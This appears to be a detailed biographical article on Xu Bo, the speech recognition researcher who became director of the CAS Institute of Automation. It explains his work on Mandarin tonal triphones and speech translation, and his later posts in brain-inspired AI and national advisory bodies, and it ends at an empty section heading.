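# Xu Bo: from speech recognition researcher to director of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences

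## Who is Xu Bo, and where was he trained?

Xu Bo (徐波) is a Chinese researcher in speech and language processing. He took his master's degree and doctorate at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and later became the institute's director. His career runs from the Mandarin speech recognisers of the 1990s to the large AI models that the institute has released since 2021. It offers a view of Chinese AI research in state laboratories, which gets less attention than the work of companies.

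### The academy and its Institute of Automation

Like national academies elsewhere, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) elects eminent scientists as members and advises the government. It also does research on a very large scale, which many of the others do not. CAS's *Who We Are* dates the academy to 1949 and counts more than 100 research institutes, three universities and, as of July 2026, 888 members. McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *Fueling China's Innovation*, also list companies and think tanks, and rank CAS among the most important scientific research organisations in the world.

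The institutes do the research and have considerable freedom in how they do it. Each is a separate legal entity that manages its own internal affairs, according to a case study by DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions judge research. Headquarters in Beijing keeps overall control and steers the institutes mainly by evaluating them. Over the past two decades, those evaluations have moved from counting outputs towards judging whether an institute has produced major results.

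The Institute of Automation (CASIA) dates from October 1956. In 1968 the state moved the entire institute into the space programme, renamed it and gave it a military number, according to a profile of about 2014 on the recruitment site Zhaopin. CAS set up a new Institute of Automation in 1970. Before the move, the institute worked on control science, the theory of keeping machines and processes on course, and some of that work went into weapons. *CASIA Celebrates 45th Anniversary* (edu.cn, 2001) reports that Tan Tieniu, then the institute's president, listed China's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite among the projects it had helped.

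After 1978 the institute turned to pattern recognition, which means getting computers to identify things in images, handwriting and sound. The State Planning Commission paid for a national pattern recognition laboratory, one of China's first group of national laboratories. Planning began in 1984 and the laboratory opened in August 1987. CASIA's *模式识别国家重点实验室*, an article on the laboratory's history, lists three main lines of work: the basic theory of pattern recognition, image processing and computer vision, and speech and language. Xu's field, speech recognition, was therefore one of the institute's core subjects.

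CASIA now presents itself as an AI institute. Its 2024 budget, *2024年度部门预算* (2024), gives priority to brain-inspired AI and robots, systems that combine several kinds of data, and decision-making in competitive settings. Its projects extend to a 13 million yuan effort to measure sugar cane plants to help breeders. In early 2025 the headlines on CASIA's website covered a study of how a macaque's brain guides its hand, a wearable device for magnetic brain stimulation and a method of aligning multimodal language models. Li Xundian reported in *获得国际大赛冠军,破解“动作幻觉”难题,中国团队为机器人装上“智能大脑”* (2026) that a team under the institute's pattern recognition laboratory had beaten 525 others that year in a contest for world models, which let a robot predict the results of an action before it moves.

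CASIA expected 981 million yuan of new income in 2024. About 31% of that was the government's direct grant, and about 67% was classed as income from the institute's own professional activities. The institute also carried over 1.19 billion yuan from earlier years. It planned to spend 82% of its budget on specific projects and only 18% on salaries and running costs, so much of its work depends on winning and delivering projects.

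CASIA also starts companies. In 1984 it founded a technology group whose handwriting recognition system, according to edu.cn, held 60% of the Chinese market by 2001. A 2016 policy gave research teams 85% of the proceeds when the institute turned their results into shares in a new firm, and let staff who left to found one keep their institute employment for three years. *自动化所孵化公司“中科闻歌”登陆港交所* (Zhao Guangli, 2026) describes these terms and reports on one such firm, which listed in Hong Kong in June 2026 under the stock code 1956, the year CASIA was founded.

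### Director and Party secretary

A CAS institute normally has two heads, a director who runs the research and administration and a Party secretary who leads the institute's Communist Party committee. The CAS Party group's *中国科学院领导人员兼职和科技成果转化激励管理办法* (2016), a set of rules on outside posts, treats both as principal heads of the unit and limits them equally. With approval, each may usually hold up to three posts in bodies such as learned societies and foundations. Neither may normally hold a post in a company, except a defence or national security firm in which the institute has a stake.

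The two jobs overlap in practice. For instance, *Executive Board*, from the academy's oceanology institute (IOCAS), lists a director and a Party secretary who is also a deputy director.

Final authority over an institute seems to have shifted from its director to its Party committee. Rules issued for the Beijing institutes by the Party committee of the CAS Beijing branch (2009) describe an institute's Party committee as a political core that supervises and that supports the director in exercising lawful powers. The committee serves five years and changes at the same time as the management. Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun (2025) write in *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* that state research institutes now mainly work under a system in which the director is responsible for the institute "under the leadership of the Party committee". CASIA's own arrangements may differ in detail from this general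 description, but not every decision it has taken in recent years can be assumed to be its director's personal choice.

### His education

Xu has a bachelor's degree in engineering from Zhejiang University, and a master's in engineering and a doctorate from CASIA. These details come from *Bo Xu*, his staff profile at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), where he has also headed the automation department. The profile doesn't give the years of his degrees, his supervisor or his thesis subject, and no other known public source does either.

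According to the profile, Xu worked on tonal triphones, units of speech that take account of tone, at the end of the 1990s. The earliest conference paper listed under his name in one database is from 1991. If that paper is his, he was probably a graduate student or a new researcher around then, a few years after the pattern recognition laboratory opened. He may well have studied in that laboratory, since speech was one of its main fields and he later sat on its academic committee, but this is a guess.

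### How a speech recogniser of the 1990s worked

The systems of that period treated recognition as a problem of probability. The program cut the incoming sound into short overlapping slices, typically one every hundredth of a second, and reduced each slice to a few numbers describing its mix of frequencies. Call the whole series of numbers O, and call any possible sentence W. The program looks for the sentence with the highest P(W | O), the probability of those words given that sound. Nobody can measure this directly for every sentence in a language, but Bayes' rule breaks it into pieces that can be estimated:

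P(W | O) = P(O | W) × P(W) / P(O)

The sound is the same for every candidate sentence, so P(O) does not affect the comparison. This leaves P(O | W), which the acoustic model estimates, and P(W), which the language model estimates. The search finds the sentence that makes their product largest.

**The acoustic model** estimates how likely a given sequence of words is to produce the recorded sound. The standard tool was the hidden Markov model, which represents each speech unit, such as a vowel, as a short chain of states. Each state has probabilities for producing different kinds of sound slices, and for either repeating or moving to the next state. Slow speech repeats states more often, so one model can cover fast and slow speech. Engineers set the probabilities from recordings with known transcripts.

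A speech recogniser's performance depends heavily on which units of sound it models. A vowel sounds different after "m" than after "sh", so recognisers did better with triphones, which model a sound together with the sounds on either side of it. Mandarin also uses tone to distinguish words. *Mǎi* means "buy" and *mài* means "sell", and they differ almost entirely in pitch.

Basic training of an acoustic model raises the probability that the model gives to each recording under its correct transcript. Discriminative training also lowers the scores of competing wrong transcripts. By 2008, it had become one of the most important training methods in mainstream systems, according to Yan's doctoral thesis at USTC, *Discriminative Training of Acoustic Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

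**The language model** estimates how likely a string of words is, without using the audio. A common version estimated each word's probability from only the two words before it, by counting how often that word followed that pair in a large body of text. It then multiplied these probabilities along the sentence. This method is crude, but Chinese speech recognition badly needs it because different words can sound identical. The syllables *gōngshì*, tones included, can mean "formula", "official business", "military offensive" or "fortifications". An acoustic model cannot tell these apart, but the language model can if the previous word is "mathematical".

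**The search** exists because there are far too many sentences to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. The usual answer was to move through the sound slice by slice and to keep, for each state, only the best path leading to it:

best score of state *j* now = max over *i* of (best score of state *i* one slice ago × probability of moving from *i* to *j*) × probability that *j* produces the current slice

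Discarding the other paths loses nothing. Two paths that reach the same state can continue in the same ways, so the one with the lower score can never overtake the other. (With a language model, "the same state" has to include the last word or two.) Even this was too slow for a large vocabulary, so engineers also used beam search, which drops any path whose score falls too far below the best one. Beam search can discard the correct sentence, because its opening sometimes scores poorly.

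Memory was also a constraint. *A Two-Layer Lexical Tree Based Beam Search in Continuous Chinese Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Zheng and Wu, 2001) arranges the vocabulary as a tree, the usual way to let words that begin with the same sounds share a branch, and splits the tree into two layers so that the acoustic information takes up little space.

*Study on continuous Chinese speech recognition system for speaker-dependent and topic-constrained applications* describes a Chinese system from 1992 that had all three parts. It used hidden Markov models for the sounds and, in place of word statistics, a fixed grammar of permitted sentences. At each time slice, the search considered several points where the speaker might be moving from one word to the next. The system accepted continuous speech, but was still limited to a set topic and a speaker it had been trained on. Its designers intended it for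 information enquiries, and wrote that a public service would have to wait until machines could recognise unfamiliar speakers.

### Other people called Xu Bo

Several researchers share the name Xu Bo, written with the same two characters, 徐波. CAS has at least two others, both with staff pages at the academy's university, UCAS. One studies plants of the pea family at the Chengdu Institute of Biology, and the other is a plant biologist at the Institute of Botany in Beijing. The easiest to confuse with the speech researcher is an oncologist, profiled in Chongqing University's *徐波*, who works on AI in cancer treatment and was the founding editor of the journal *Intelligent Oncology*. A search for "徐波" and "artificial intelligence" can easily return the oncologist instead.

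People named Xu Bo are even harder to tell apart in the Latin alphabet, because different Chinese characters can share the same spelling. The computer science bibliography dblp numbers people with the same name, and its entry for *Bo Xu 0011* lists 28 others. Number 0002, affiliated with the automation department at USTC, matches Xu's profile. Number 0006 is at Zhejiang University, where Xu took his first degree, but works in optics. Number 0011 is also at CASIA, and his entry includes a note not to confuse him with 0002.

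In the August 2024 version of that entry, seven of the eleven items have two authors called Bo Xu. One is a 2024 speech recognition paper by Fangyuan Wang, Bo Xu and Bo Xu. The sorting does not look fully reliable either. Under 0011, dblp also lists the proceedings of Interspeech 2020, a major speech conference, with Bo Xu as one of three editors. Editing them is a job for a senior figure in the field, so the proceedings may well belong under 0002. It is also unclear who 0011 is. One candidate is a 徐博 who joined CASIA as a doctoral student in September 2007, according to CUHK's *Bo Xu(徐博)*, but nothing public ties him to the number.

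All this affects the figure of 495 papers between 1991 and 2024, which comes from the *Bo Xu* entry in the CSAuthors database. The affiliations in the entry match his, and most of the titles are on plausible subjects such as speech recognition, translation and spiking neural networks. But the list also includes a 2019 study of how social media affects employees' job satisfaction, which looks like somebody else's work. Some items appear twice, first as a preprint and then as a journal article, and a 2022 correction to a 2018 paper on drones counts as a separate paper. The list may also omit papers of his that are filed under another number.

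Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of Xu's own work. The list has about 30 items for 2024 alone, which is the output of a large research group that includes his name on its papers. The total of 495 is best taken as a sign that he has published a great deal over three decades. Attributing a particular paper to him requires his name in Chinese characters, a second affiliation such as USTC, or a mention in his own profile, because "Bo Xu, CASIA" on the title page is not enough to identify him.

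## What did he contribute to speech recognition and translation?

Xu's staff profile at USTC credits him with the tonal triphone and with a search method that weighed sound, language and tone together, both from the late 1990s. He then worked on speech translation and on systems for monitoring broadcasts and grading people's speech. His early papers are easier to attribute than his later ones because they come from the pattern recognition laboratory, match the subjects in his profile and often name the same colleague, Huang Taiyi.

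### Why Mandarin is hard for a recogniser

Mandarin has only about 400 different syllables without tone, and roughly 1,300 with it, so each syllable has to represent many words. The language has four full tones and a neutral one, as in the particle *ma* that turns a statement into a question. In *Large Vocabulary Mandarin Speech Recognition with Different Approaches in Modeling Tones*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory count all five and treat them as necessary for separating confusable words. They also justify the work commercially, arguing that dictation had more to offer in Chinese than in English because Chinese was hard to type.

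Tone is a movement of pitch across a whole syllable, but a recogniser processes one short slice of sound at a time. The numbers usually used to describe a slice mostly reflect the shape of the speaker's mouth and contain little information about pitch. Pitch also varies between speakers, so one person's high tone can be lower than another's low tone, and it tends to fall towards the end of a sentence. Neighbouring tones also affect each other. For example, the third tone becomes the second before another third tone, so *nǐ hǎo* ("hello") is pronounced *ní hǎo*.

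Cao, Deng and colleagues, including Xu and Huang, tried to measure this variation in *Decision tree based Mandarin tone model and its application to speech recognition* (2000). They sorted the tones of continuous speech by every factor they thought might matter, and ended up with 29 distinct patterns instead of five. A syllable's tone pattern depended on the neighbouring tones, as expected, but also on the syllable's position in its word and the type of consonant and vowel in it.

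### Tonal triphones

Researchers usually divide a Mandarin syllable into an initial, the opening consonant if there is one, and a final, everything after it. In *mài chē* ("sell a car"), the first syllable has the initial *m* and the final *ai*. An ordinary triphone for that final is "*ai*, after *m* and before *ch*", and the tonal triphone also specifies that the *ai* is in the fourth tone. The acoustic model can then hold different probabilities for the *ai* of "sell" and the *ai* of "buy", which an ordinary triphone does not distinguish.

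The difficulty is the number of units. A hypothetical system with 25 consonant units and 35 vowel units has 60 units in total and 60³ = 216,000 possible triphones. If each vowel unit has five tone variants, there are 25 + 175 = 200 units. Counting only the tone of the middle sound gives 60 × 200 × 60 = 720,000 triphones, and counting the neighbours' tones as well gives 200³ = 8,000,000. Mandarin never puts two of these consonant units side by side, but that rule removes less than 3% of the 8 million.

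No laboratory could record enough speech to train so many. A hundred hours of talk, at four syllables a second, contains about 1.4 million syllables and so fewer than 3 million initials and finals. Most of the 8 million triphones would never occur in it. Similar triphones therefore have to share parameters, and a decision tree is a way of choosing which ones:

1. Collect every recorded example of one sound, such as fourth-tone *ai*, whatever its neighbours.
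2. Go through a list of yes-or-no questions about the neighbours. Is the sound before it a nasal, like *m* or *n*? Is the sound after it a hiss, like *s* or *sh*? For each question, work out how much better two separate models would fit the examples than one model does.
3. Split the examples with the best question, then repeat the process within each half.
4. Stop when the improvement is too small or a group has too few examples. All the triphones in a final group share one set of parameters.

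A common measure of fit in step 2 is the probability that a bell curve gives to the examples. For a single measurement, with *n* examples of variance *v* splitting into groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the improvement is

gain = ½ (*n* ln *v* − *n*₁ ln *v*₁ − *n*₂ ln *v*₂)

If a question splits 1,000 examples with a variance of 4 into two groups of 500, each with a variance of 1, the gain is 500 × ln 4, or about 693. If both groups still have a variance of 4, the gain is zero. The tree can also be used for triphones that never occurred in the recordings, because the program can answer the questions about any triphone and follow the branches to a group.

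English recognisers already used decision trees, but work on Mandarin mostly relied on diphones, which account for only one neighbouring sound. In *Triphone models for mandarin speech recognition based on decision tree*, Gao, Xu and Huang (2000) built diphone and triphone systems and found that triphones, which account for both neighbours, cut the error rate by 24.7%. This figure measures the benefit of including the second neighbour but does not isolate the effect of tone. Gao and colleagues also compared two sets of basic units, drew up general rules for writing the trees' questions and checked how many of the possible triphones their recordings covered.

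Xu had put tone into his acoustic models some years earlier. *Speaker-independent dictation of Chinese speech with 32k vocabulary* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 1996) describes a system whose sound models depended on tone, the neighbouring syllable and whether the sound came at the start or end of the speech. They trained it on a purpose-built set of recordings from 120 speakers. It matched the sound in two passes for speed, and its language model used pairs and triples of words. It got 90% of characters right in almost real time on a Pentium PC with no special signal-processing chip.

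Xu's program took dictation from speakers it didn't already know, with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, whereas the Chinese system of 1992 needed a known speaker and a set topic. But it still got one character in ten wrong, so a user would have had to correct most sentences.

The 1996 paper shows that Xu was combining tone with context earlier than his profile suggests. It is less clear whether he was the first to do so. Other groups were doing similar work by 1999. Ho, Liu and colleagues (1999), in *Phonetic state tied-mixture tone modeling for large vocabulary continuous Mandarin speech recognition*, treated tone as a property of the vowel part of the syllable and modelled pitch separately from the rest of the sound. Zhao, Wang and Lu (1999), in *Research on Context-Dependent Acoustical Unit (Triphone) for Mandarin Continuous Speech Recognition*, also used decision trees to build Mandarin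 triphones. Both papers are later than Xu's, which supports the claim that he originated the concept, but that claim comes from his own university.

Whether to use tonal units was still an open question in 2013, when Wang, Li and Lee tested recognisers with both tonal and toneless units in *An Experimental Analysis on Integrating Multi-Stream Spectro-Temporal, Cepstral and Pitch Information*.

### Adding tone to the search

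A recogniser can also handle tone in a separate step. It first finds the most likely syllables without tones, and a second program then works out the tones. The weakness is that the first step may already have thrown away the correct syllables, and the second has no means of recovering them. An integrated search avoids this by counting tone while the candidates are still competing. In logarithms, so that the probabilities add up instead of multiplying, a typical total is

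score = log P(sound | words) + *a* × log P(words) + *b* × log P(pitch | words)

Engineers choose the weights *a* and *b* by trying different values on recordings.

In a made-up example, someone says *mài chē*, "sell a car", and both weights are 1. Without pitch, "buy" and "sell" sound the same, so each gets −50 for sound. "Buy a car" is more common than "sell a car" in the language model's training text, so the model gives −3.0 to "buy" and −3.4 to "sell". With only these two scores, the recogniser would pick the wrong word. But the pitch fell, so the tone model gives −4.0 to "buy" and −1.0 to "sell". The totals are −57.0 for "buy" and −54.4 for "sell", so the recogniser picks "sell".

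Cao and colleagues' work is the closest published match to the profile's description of Xu's search. They added the tone score at the level of the word, which fits their finding about position, because a candidate word gives the program the position and sounds of each syllable, and from these it can work out which of the 29 pitch patterns the syllable should have. Adding the tone score reduced character errors by 15.2%. If that is a proportional cut, as such figures usually are, a system that got 20 characters in 100 wrong would now get about 17 wrong. Tone helped, but the language model was presumably already resolving many of the confusions.

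Xu's laboratory called its large-vocabulary recogniser Sinohear. Gao, Xu and colleagues, again including Huang, reported on it at an international conference in *Update progress of Sinohear* (2000). The group also tried its methods on Cantonese with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In *Acoustic modeling for Chinese speech recognition* (2000), Gao, Lee and colleagues reported that 81.7% of syllables were correctly recognised in Mandarin and 75.5% in Cantonese. They attributed the gap to differences in the dialects, the training recordings and the questions used in the two decision trees. The Mandarin figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% of 1996, which was for characters in a full dictation system, where a language model could correct acoustic errors.

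These percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be added up into one measure of progress. They do show that the group was getting useful improvements from several parts of the recogniser at once.

According to the profile, this work won Xu a first prize for best paper at what must be the International Symposium on Chinese Spoken Language Processing. The symposium met in Singapore from 7 to 9 December 1998. Seide and Wang (1998) presented a rival recogniser there in *Phonetic Modelling In the Philips Chinese Continuous-Speech Recognition System*. CSAuthors lists two papers by Xu at that meeting. The winner is probably *Class-Triphone Acoustic Modelling Based On Decision Tree for Mandarin Continuous Speech Recognition*, since its subject and date fit. This is not certain, because he also had about ten papers at the symposium in 2000.

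### Speech translation and C-STAR III

A machine that translates speech needs a recogniser, a translator and a voice synthesiser, and the translator has to cope with the recogniser's mistakes. C-STAR, an international consortium of laboratories, began working on the problem in 1992. *Worldwide Ongoing Activities On Multilingual Speech to Speech Translation*, by Lazzari, Waibel and Zong, describes C-STAR's public demonstrations in 1995 and 1999 as important in showing that the technology was feasible. The 1999 demonstration ended a phase that, according to the Japanese research institute ATR, had begun with a reorganisation in 1994.

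C-STAR III, the phase in which Xu took part, put more weight on measurement. Its members set up evaluation campaigns in which different laboratories translated the same material, so that they could compare methods directly. Sharing the material also made it harder for a laboratory to succeed by choosing sentences that suited its own system. *Speech to Speech Translation* (Lazzari, 2005) lists Xu's laboratory and Capinfo, a Beijing company, among the consortium's members. According to his profile, Xu was the Chinese representative and greatly advanced speech translation in China.

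CASIA ran China's first government-funded project on speech translation from January 1999 to December 2002. Xu's main partner in this field was Zong Chengqing, a colleague in the same laboratory. In 2000 they and Huang published a design for a Chinese-to-English system. Another of Xu's papers that year dealt with hotel reservations, a narrow topic that keeps the vocabulary small and makes the speaker's next sentence easier to predict.

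The group worked on two methods of translation. One, the interlingua method, converts a sentence into a language-independent description of its meaning, then uses that description to produce a sentence in the other language. "How much is a double room?" becomes something like *request-information, price, room, double*. This suits a consortium with many languages. Six languages have 30 directions of translation between them, but with a shared description they need only six programs to analyse sentences and six to produce them. But somebody has to define the possible meanings in advance, which is manageable for hotel bookings and very hard for general conversation.

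The other method is statistical, and works much like speech recognition. For a Chinese sentence C, the program looks for the English sentence E with the highest P(C | E) × P(E). P(C | E) is estimated from a large set of existing translations, and P(E) comes from an ordinary language model for English. *Statistical Speech-to-Speech Translation with Multilingual Speech Recognition and Bilingual-Chunk Parsing* (Xu, Zhang and Zong, 2003) describes a prototype of this kind, which they built to translate in both directions between Chinese and English. They added information about sentence structure by matching chunks, short groups of words that correspond in the two languages. Zhang Shuwu had also worked with Xu on the 1996 dictation system.

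By 2005 the group had a phrase-based translation program. *The CASIA Phrase-Based Machine Translation System* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2005), which Xu and Zong co-wrote, describes how the program estimated probabilities for whole phrases instead of single words and used fixed templates for numbers. The program could also add words that had no counterpart in the original. Chinese has no word for "the", so a program that translated only the words in the original would leave it out.

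Xu and his colleagues designed the 2003 prototype for a multilingual information service at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. A national high-technology programme had begun funding the service in 2002, in a project led by CASIA and Capinfo. Its only foreign partner was Alex Waibel, a pioneer of speech translation who led groups at Carnegie Mellon University and in Karlsruhe. For the joint system with Waibel, CASIA used the interlingua method, collected the Chinese data and handled recognition, analysis, sentence production and synthesis for Chinese. The partners showed a first version at a science exhibition in Beijing in May 2004. This account comes from Lazzari and colleagues, including Waibel and Zong, who took part in the work.

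CASIA also signed an agreement with ATR and the Korean institute ETRI to build a translator for travel conversations in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. ATR was interested because it had started adding Chinese to its translation system in March 2000, and its *Toward Automated Chinese-to-Japanese Interpretation* also cites a potentially large market.

### SimuTalk

Xu supervised SimuTalk, a later CASIA translator. The National University of Singapore (2013) reported that May that researchers had demonstrated it at the university's InnovFest. The team belonged to the China-Singapore Institute of Digital Media, where Xu was co-director. SimuTalk was patented and had a beta (test) version. The university describes it as a Chinese-English speech recognition tool, but its Chinese name, 紫冬口译 (Zidong Kouyi), means "Zidong interpreting", which suggests that it was meant for translation. CASIA later used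 a similar name, with a different character for *dong*, for its Zidong Taichu models, which also handle speech. There are no public figures for how well SimuTalk translated or how many people used it.

### Monitoring broadcasts and grading speech

According to Xu's profile, organisations have used his speech research since 2005 to monitor radio and television and to grade spoken language automatically. The profile lists no customers or products. His publications listed in CSAuthors give some idea of the methods. They include papers from 2006 and 2007 on finding keywords in speech, and several from 2009 to 2011 on detecting pronunciation errors.

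With keyword spotting, a monitoring system doesn't have to transcribe everything correctly. The program compares how well a stretch of sound fits the keyword with how well it fits speech in general, and raises an alert if the difference is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real occurrences but also produces more false alerts, so the right setting depends on how many alerts the staff can check. Such a system could confirm that a paid advertisement was broadcast or look for forbidden content, but it is unknown which of these Xu's customers wanted.

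Grading turns the usual problem round, because the computer already has the sentence that the learner is supposed to read. A common method lines up the recording with the expected sounds and gives each one a score:

score = [log P(O | expected sound) − log P(O | best-fitting sound)] / number of slices

Here O is the stretch of recording being scored. The score is zero if the expected sound is the best fit, and negative if another sound fits better. A learner who says "sink" for "think" loses points on the first consonant. The method works less well for strong accents, where the models themselves may fit badly. Several papers under Xu's name deal with specific pronunciation errors, including wrong stress in children's English and wrong tones in heavily accented Mandarin.

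### The move to neural networks

In the 2010s neural networks gradually replaced hidden Markov models. They first scored the sounds and later turned speech directly into text, so engineers no longer needed to design triphones by hand. Xu's group took part in this change. Its 2018 paper *Speech-Transformer* applied the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to speech. Another of its papers that year compared syllables, characters and other units for recognizing Mandarin. Identical-sounding words remained a problem, and a 2024 paper under Xu's name used images of the context to tell them apart.

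### Honours

Besides the best-paper prize, USTC lists a second prize in the CAS awards for natural science and technological progress and a first prize in the Wang Xuan awards for media technology. Xu probably won the Wang Xuan prize for broadcast monitoring, since this is the only work for the media in his profile, which would date the prize to 2005 or later. The CAS prize could have been for speech recognition or translation.

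His other honours were for him as a researcher rather than for one piece of work. CAS named him a distinguished young scholar and gave him a similar title jointly with the Pacific Century Group, a Hong Kong investment company. He was also a national candidate in the New Century Talents Project, a government scheme to identify promising researchers. No known public source gives the years of these honours or the official reasons for them.

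## How did he become director, and what other posts has he held?

Xu was director of CASIA by June 2021, when USTC posted his staff profile, and other accounts still gave him that title in June 2023 and September 2025. His route to the job is harder to follow because most of his posts are listed without dates.

### The directorship

Some sources call Xu the president of CASIA and others its director. Both words translate *suǒzhǎng*, the Chinese title for the head of a research institute, so they refer to the same job.

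Tan Tieniu, who headed the institute at its 45th anniversary in 2001, left the post of director in September 2007, according to the staff page that CASIA (2009) created for him and later updated. This is the last change of director with a firm date. Wang Donglin, a processor designer, seems to have been director for much of the almost fourteen years between Tan's departure and the date of Xu's profile. He is therefore Xu's most likely predecessor, but the date of the handover is uncertain.

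Xu had probably been director for some years by 2021. In November 2017 the science ministry gave him a seat on a national advisory committee, and ministries tend to give such seats to heads of institutes. This is only an inference, and it doesn't show which year he became director.

Xu rose more slowly than Tan had. Tan was a lecturer at the University of Reading in England until the end of 1997, joined CASIA in January 1998 and was running the institute by 2001. Tan also served as assistant to the director and as head of the pattern recognition laboratory. Xu had been working on CASIA's speech recognisers since at least the mid-1990s, but his earliest dated management post was co-director of the China-Singapore Institute of Digital Media, which he held in May 2013. He may have been a deputy director of CASIA before he became director, which would be a common step, but the dated sources don't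 establish whether he was.

According to Tan's staff page, Tan headed the pattern recognition laboratory from June 2007 to December 2013, so Xu cannot have held that job in those years. Xu's known role there was a seat on the academic committee. In a Chinese state laboratory, this panel of senior scientists advises on research directions and reviews results but does not manage the staff or the budget.

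Xu continued to be credited on research as director. In 2024 the Chinese Association of Automation gave a first prize in natural science for work on large spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. The association lists a 徐波 last of five contributors and CASIA first of three institutions. It doesn't match people to institutions, but the subject fits his recent papers and this is almost certainly him. The association has its offices at CASIA, so the prize is weaker evidence of outside recognition than one from an unconnected body.

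A CASIA director also has to satisfy the academy, the Party and the staff. In January 2025 the institute held one meeting to assess its leadership team, convene the staff congress, report on what it had corrected after an inspection and survey satisfaction with the results. CASIA's website had carried an inspection notice in October 2023, probably for the same inspection. The Party regularly uses such inspections to check how senior officials run an institution. The headlines about the meeting and the inspection give no findings and do not mention Xu. In March 2025 Wang Huning, one of the seven members of the Party's top leadership body, visited the institute with colleagues from the national political advisory conference, a sign of how much political attention it was getting by then.

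The latest date for which a source names Xu as director is September 2025, and it is unclear whether he still held the post in December 2026. The dated mentions of him as director span a little over four years. Management at CAS institutes in Beijing normally changes every five years, so these mentions don't show whether CAS ever reappointed him.

### The brain science centre

CAS set up the forerunner of the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology (CEBSIT) in 2014. It was one of several "centres of excellence", which were supposed to let researchers from different institutes work together on a scientific problem without all moving to one place. The academy built it around its Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai. CASIA joined in 2015, when the centre added AI as a second field and "intelligence technology" to its name.

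Neuroscientists needed people who could build computer models and analyse very large sets of recordings. AI researchers hoped that studying the brain would help them design machines that learn from fewer examples and use less power. In 2016 Xu and Tan co-wrote an article in the journal *Neuron* with the neuroscientist Poo Muming and others on China's planned national brain project. The plan centred on basic research into how the brain produces thought, with brain disease and brain-inspired AI as its two main applications.

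CASIA remained separate from the centre, and its researchers took second posts there while keeping their positions at the institute in Beijing. One of them is Yi Zeng, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. BrainCog, the website of a CASIA software project, lists him as the head of a laboratory at CASIA and a principal investigator, or research group leader, at CEBSIT.

Xu seems to have had a more senior position. Author notes in some of his group's papers list him as deputy director of CEBSIT as well as director of CASIA, but they don't show when he took the post or whether he has left it. The title would make sense for the head of the centre's main AI partner. How much of the centre's work he directed is less clear, since the scientific leadership was in Shanghai.

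The Institute of Neuroscience's undated *Current Leadership* page lists Poo as scientific director and does not include Xu. This is weak evidence that Xu was not deputy director, because the page covers only the Shanghai institute's own managers. Someone whose main job was in Beijing could have held a post in the wider centre without appearing on it.

### The laboratory approved in 2025

In January 2025 the science ministry approved a State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology, which grew out of an older neuroscience laboratory. CEBSIT hosts it, with CASIA and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) as partners. State key laboratories are the main national system for funding long-term research in chosen fields, and in recent years the ministry has been reorganising them into larger units.

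SIAT's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the laboratory's research on how nerve cells form concepts, generalise from what they have learned and make flexible decisions. The laboratory also develops ways to record and alter brain activity, and aims to use its findings to design AI systems and brain-machine interfaces.

CASIA contributes engineers as well as AI researchers. Qin Fangbo, an associate researcher there, builds robots that implant electrodes in the brain. The electrodes are finer and softer than a hair, so a surgeon would struggle to place many of them by hand. The robot uses cameras to guide each one into the cortex. Qin's UCAS page lists both CASIA's laboratory for brain mapping and brain-inspired intelligence and the new state laboratory, which suggests that researchers at the new laboratory hold double posts,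 as they do at CEBSIT.

It isn't known whether Xu has a personal role in the laboratory. SIAT's description names no one. He was probably director of CASIA when the institutes put the proposal together, and he would then normally have had to agree to CASIA's part in it. But this would have been part of his job at CASIA and would not make him an officer of the laboratory.

### The Strategic Advisory Committee

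In July 2017 China's cabinet published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry held a meeting on 15 November that year to start carrying it out. At the meeting Wang Zhigang, who was about to become science minister, announced a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee. It would advise the government on what he called "major deployments" in AI, meaning large plans and projects.

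The fullest account in English is by Murphy, who leads translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and reviewed the Chinese official and press reports. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, headed the committee. Sixteen other members were also academicians, elected members of that academy or of CAS. The remaining ten were five people from companies, two professors, and three people the ministry listed as researchers: Xu, Li Bin and Zhao Chunjiang.

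"Researcher" sounds junior in English, but it probably translates *yánjiūyuán*, the top rank for scientists at a research institute and roughly equal to a full professor. The label shows that Xu was not an academician in November 2017. Seventeen of the committee's 27 members were academicians, a higher scientific honour than his, and his position at CASIA is the most likely reason he was included.

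The published list omits the researchers' employers, and Xu Bo is a common name, so the member could be someone else. But CASIA posted the ministry's announcement on its own news pages six days after the meeting, which suggests that its Xu Bo had joined. His field was also well represented. Hu Yu came from iFlytek, a speech technology company that grew out of USTC, and Wang Haifeng of the search company Baidu was known for his work in machine translation. The other three company members came from Alibaba, Tencent and Horizon Robotics, a maker of chips for cars.

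The committee could not make decisions. The November meeting also set up a Promotion Office, with representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, to carry out the plan. Min Wanli, the member from Alibaba, told a business newspaper that month that the committee would give the government professional and strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. Many of the members worked for organisations that could expect to compete for the projects, which is hard to avoid when a government wants advice from specialists.

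It is unknown how much the government listened to the advisory committee. Murphy found press reports of only one event that the whole committee attended after its opening meeting, the Promotion Office's annual work conference on 15 February 2019. The committee may have met in private, and ministries can consult individual members without calling a meeting. A separate expert committee on AI governance, led by Xue Lan, who also sat on the advisory committee, published eight principles for responsible AI in June 2019. The advisory committee has no comparable public document, so its influence is hard to trace, and Xu's part in that influence is even harder to trace. There is no public sign of whether the committee still meets.

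The Ministry of Education had its own expert group on AI innovation. Xu is not known to have belonged to it.

### Universities, societies and journals

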